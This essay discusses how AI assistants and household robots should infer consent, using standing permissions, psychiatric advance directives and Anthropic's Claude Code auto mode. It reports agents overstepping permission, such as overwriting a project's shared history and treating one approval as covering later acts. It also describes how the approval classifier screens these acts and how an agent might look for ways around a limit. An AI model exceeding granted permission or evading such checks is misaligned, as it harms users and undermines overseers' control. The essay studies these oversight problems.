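The author thinks that requiring the owner's explicit consent to every act, though simpler, is so impractical that it is almost meaningless. Taken literally, it would make her approve every movement of the robot's arm. If the robot knows she likes cream in her coffee, it should add the cream without asking each time or waiting for her to state a general rule.

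The robot therefore has to rely partly on consent inferred from context. Between people who know each other well, a glance can be enough. Explicit words can also mislead. If somebody has threatened the owner into saying yes, the robot shouldn't infer that she consents.

Explicit consent reduces the risk of misunderstanding, which is why people often insist on it when the stakes are high. The author would keep this advantage by requiring more confidence for more important acts, so in practice anything important would need a clear yes.

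A small calculation shows how such a rule could work. Suppose a question costs the owner q in annoyance, acting without her consent costs her w, and the robot thinks there is a probability p that she has consented. Acting without asking is then better if (1 − p)w is less than q, which means

p > 1 − q/w

If asking a question does 1 unit of harm and pouring unwanted cream does 5, the robot should be at least 80% sure before it pours. If selling her car without permission does 10,000 units of harm, it should be at least 99.99% sure, and it is unlikely to be that sure without asking.

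Unlike the off-switch game, this calculation leaves out the benefit of the act, because p is the chance that Ana has agreed, not that she would gain. She has said no, so p is close to zero whether the other account pays 4% or 40%. The weak point is w, because the author warns that measuring importance raises safety problems of its own, and an assistant that considers a savings transfer trivial will accept weak evidence that Ana agreed to it.

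### What the owner has to understand

When a reader asked for a clearer definition, the author suggested that a person gives informed consent to X if she wants X and understands the consequences of the AI doing X. Here X is roughly a probability distribution over the plans the AI might carry out. An owner who sends the robot for bananas agrees to a range of likely plans without choosing its route, and a bizarre plan falls outside that range.

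Nobody understands all the consequences of any action. When a robot walks to the shop, it disturbs the air slightly, and since weather magnifies small disturbances, the walk may change which hurricanes hit which cities years later. The robot's owner can still consent to the walk, because any other walk would have effects of the same kind. But if the robot walked in exactly the way needed to set off hurricanes that caused an economic collapse, she would have to consent to that separately.

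This difference is hard to state as a rule. The author compares the problem to designing an impact measure, which calculates how much an AI's action changes the world so that designers can penalise large changes. A measure for consent would have to calculate how far the results of an act depart from what the person expected.

Ana's case shows why this is difficult even when no hurricane is involved. If the assistant moves her money with her agreement, the rate may fall, she may owe tax on the interest, and the new bank will send her letters. To consent, she presumably has to understand whichever of these would affect her decision. But the assistant can't tell which ones would without knowing what she cares about, and relying on consent was partly meant to avoid having to work that out.

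The author admits that to know whether a person's consent is informed, the robot has to infer what she believes, and that to know whether she has consented at all, it has to infer what she wants. People are inconsistent and make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't directly reveal what they believe or want. A system that learns people's values has the same problem, and the author suspects that the problem may be worse for a consent-based system.

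The robot would need an exception for babies and others who can't consent. Some acts also affect people who never dealt with the robot. No one could get consent from all of humanity, so the author considers requiring it only from the people an act affects. A low-impact act would then need only a few people's consent, but an act that shaped the whole future might need everyone's.

The author doesn't know how to develop this idea, which also causes trouble on a small scale. A robot that mows the lawn at seven in the morning affects the neighbours, but few people think each neighbour must consent to each mowing. People rely on shared rules about noise and property. A consent-based robot would also need such rules, because it has to know which decisions belong to whom before it can tell whose consent to get.

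### Would a good enough assistant need the rule?

One reader objected that autonomy is just one of the things people value, so an AI that had learned their values would respect their autonomy wherever they cared about it. The reader saw no reason to impose autonomy on people who didn't care about it.

The author replied that people could say the same about corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Designers want systems to be corrigible in case they have learned the wrong values, and requiring consent protects against the same mistakes. If a machine has misread what a person wants, she has a chance to notice when she learns what it is about to do. Requiring consent also makes it harder for a machine to satisfy people by changing what they want, because that usually involves fooling them. Since the machine may do only what its owner understands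 and approves, it is not allowed to resist being shut down unless she has agreed that it can.

The reader thought people want a corrigible AI only because it helps them get other things, but may want autonomy for its own sake. A system that had learned their values would therefore respect their autonomy, but might stop being corrigible if it predicted that another approach would better give them what they wanted. But the reader accepted that respect for autonomy could also work as a safeguard. The author admitted that if somebody got value learning exactly right, a built-in rule about consent would only make the system worse.

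This exchange matters most for helpers that are usually right. If Ana's assistant had learned her values perfectly, it would already know whether she wanted the final say over her savings, and it wouldn't need a separate rule. But neither the assistant nor Ana can confirm that it has learned them perfectly. A rule requiring the assistant to wait for her answer works even if both of them wrongly believe it has.

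Another reader thought that consent might be easier for a machine to learn than human values as a whole, so that even a fairly weak system could behave well. But the reader worried that the consent rule only limits what the robot may do and gives it no reason to become better at respecting consent, whereas a corrigible system that is trying to help has a reason to become more corrigible, since its owner would prefer that. A robot bound only by the rule might keep to the wording of its owner's permission while looking for ways around it.

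### Permission given in advance

The robot's owner consents to some help before she needs it, and standing permissions extend this to whole classes of acts. With these permissions, a helper may not have to choose between waiting and overriding the person. They are especially useful when the person won't have time to think clearly later.

Suppose a retired man called Tom tells his assistant to wait 24 hours before sending more than £500 to a stranger, even if he tells it to hurry. Months later, a caller claiming to be from his bank persuades him to send £8,000 to a "safe account", and the assistant holds the payment.

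London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, provide a way to describe what this does to Tom. They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are able to do and be. In their model, a person has resources x, such as money, and personal characteristics c, such as good eyesight, and lives in a society with conditions s. A way of using the resources, f, turns all this into a set of activities and states:

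b = f(x; s, c)

The person's freedom, Q, consists of every b they could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. An assistive system should help people advance the plans that matter to them. London and Heidari warn that a system meant to assist can end up unjustifiably paternalistic.

The hold takes one option away from Tom for a day, while losing £8,000 would permanently take away many. The same comparison would support holding the payments of people who never asked for a hold. Tom's standing permission is a further reason, because it makes the delay part of how he has chosen to manage his money.

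But suppose Tom objects while the caller is still on the phone, and tells the assistant to pay at once. Dougherty's rule favours a present refusal over earlier consent, as long as the person is in a suitable state of mind. Tom may not be if a stranger is rushing him, but he could give the same instruction when paying a builder who is standing in his kitchen. The delay makes a mistake in either case less serious, because it postpones his decision without taking it away. The assistant should tell him why it is waiting, and pay the next day if he still wants to. Cancelling the standing permission should also take 24 hours, because otherwise the caller would tell him to cancel it.

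Self-binding directives in psychiatry go much further. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, doctors should admit her to hospital even if she refuses. She has then decided in advance which of her conflicting wishes should take priority, the question Davis considers decisive. But the doctors would be using force on her body, not just delaying a payment, and Sun's argument that bodily integrity protects the person now objecting would still apply.

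The doctors also have to tell a symptom from a change of mind. If they treated every objection as a symptom, she could never revoke the directive. The directive is therefore safer if she names signs that other people can observe, someone independent confirms that she can no longer decide for herself, and she can revoke it whenever she is well. Even with these safeguards, if she refuses before any of those signs appear, the doctors should treat it as a real refusal.

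An AI system could also hold someone's instructions for a time when she can't speak for herself. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train an AI agent to decide for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Each person told the agent their preferences and then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed about what to do. Participants and agents agreed 86.7% of the time.

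Relatives who decide for a patient are right less often than the agent, but the comparison favors the agent because the participants had just told it what they wanted. They were also only imagining the illnesses. The result suggests that an agent can apply recently stated preferences to a new case, but it doesn't show that a dying person would still agree with what she said in a workshop.

An agent might do more good by asking again over the years. Sim and colleagues report that people seldom revise their care plans, partly because many don't know they can. Hospitals also have trouble finding plans that patients completed elsewhere. The study's participants imagined several roles for the agent, including an educational tool and a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. The researchers prefer an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks for her in conversations about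 her care.

A human sign-off is most important if the patient objects. If she can still decide for herself, her answer settles the matter. If she can't, but begs the doctors to keep her alive when the agent acting as her proxy advises against CPR, the human has to choose between her wish from years ago and her present one. Following the earlier wish can't be undone, whereas doctors who resuscitate her can reconsider her treatment later. That seems a good reason to require much stronger evidence before following the agent.

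### What coding agents do without asking

AI agents that write software have to decide many times an hour whether they have permission to act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before every change to a file and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the riskier acts in place of the user. The company made it the default for most subscribers in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts these acts.

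| Kind of act | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading and searching files | The agent goes ahead |
| Changes files inside the project | Rewriting part of a program | The agent goes ahead, because the user can review the change through version control |
| Anything else | Running shell commands, fetching web pages, changing files elsewhere | The second model checks it first |

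The second model mainly looks for acts that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks one, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve acts by hand again. The agent is also instructed not to work around a block. This addresses the reader's worry about a robot that merely obeys a limit, though an instruction doesn't guarantee the right motivation.

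Auto mode's rule about permission resembles the household robot's. The agent may do what the user asks for, but it needs the user's approval for anything it decides to do on its own. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may not pick the running job with the most similar name and delete it, because that job might belong to somebody else.

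### Approving without reading

Asking about everything failed largely because people stopped paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans offer more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain all of this difference.

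Anthropic tested attention more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Just six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed. Refusals also fell with repetition, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

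The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that rarely stop to ask. Still, the testers would have to be several times more careful on their own projects to match auto mode, and the decline within sessions suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

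Tired users also give standing permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Tom thought about scams before he gave his assistant a standing permission, but someone who clicks "don't ask again" to get rid of a message may not have thought about what the agent could do next.

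Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs. This is mildly paternalistic, because Anthropic is setting aside permissions the user gave. The user can restore them by switching to another mode, so suspending them is easier to defend than overriding a refusal.

### When an agent misreads permission

A machine that infers consent also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Auto mode let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed change to some code, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as covering later acts.

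In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for more than anyone had meant.

Anthropic could have reduced these errors by interrupting people more. The system runs a quick check, then a more careful one on anything the first flags. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of overreaching acts, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both steps, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless acts but missed more of the overreaching ones. In terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic accepted a lower p to avoid the annoyance, q, of needless interruptions.

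The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed. When the engineers also removed the user's messages, the model missed even fewer dangerous acts, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So the evidence of consent has to come from the user. Once Ana's assistant had decided that a transfer was good for her, it would be a poor judge of whether she had agreed to it.

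Permission can also become distorted as it passes between agents. If Claude gives part of a task to a second agent, that agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when Claude hands it over, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user said.

### Undo or ask first

An agent that edits files without asking follows an act-then-undo design. The person judges the finished result instead of a prediction of it, and only has to respond if she dislikes it. An ask-first design makes her decide beforehand, which takes more of her time but lets her prevent actions she couldn't undo.

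Undoing works well for program code, because version control keeps earlier versions and edits inside a project needn't affect anyone else. But whether a command can be undone can depend on when it is run. A command that returns a project to its last saved version does little harm if everything has been saved, but it destroys any unsaved work. Anthropic therefore has auto mode check for unsaved work before allowing such a command.

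Reading can do harm that closing the file doesn't undo, because a secret may stay in a person's memory or a company's records. Auto mode lets agents read files freely because reading changes nothing in them. The household robot, by contrast, needed permission even to watch. Letting an agent read freely is much more appropriate for a project that a programmer has opened to it than for Ana's letters from her doctor.

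The table applies the two designs to acts that a personal assistant might consider, assuming that the person hasn't already refused.

| Act | Better design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising a household budget | Act, and keep the old version | She can restore it in seconds |
| Moving savings between her own accounts | Act under a standing permission, and tell her the same day | She can move the money back, but only if she knows about it |
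| Paying someone for the first time | Ask, or hold the payment for a day | She may never recover the money |
| Sending a message to a former partner | Ask first | The recipient can't unread it |
| Deleting the only copy of a photograph | Ask first | Nothing can restore it |

An undo button has to be easy to use, and the person has to know it is there. Even then, she may not agree with every change she leaves in place. If she has refused, as Ana has, the assistant still lacks permission, and the button only limits how long its disobedience lasts.

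The two designs can also work together. An assistant could compare accounts, fill in the forms and draft the message to the bank, then stop before the one step it can't undo. The person would then answer one question about a complete plan instead of twenty about its parts. Users are willing to reject Claude's plans, which suggests that they would read this one.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that other people depend on. This seems at odds with its finding that testers missed most dangerous commands. The recommendation makes more sense if such reviews are rare, because testers performed worst after fifty earlier requests. But even early in a session, they let through more than four in five dangerous commands. A person's approval is therefore a much better safeguard when the request states plainly what the agent will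 do and what the person won't be able to undo.
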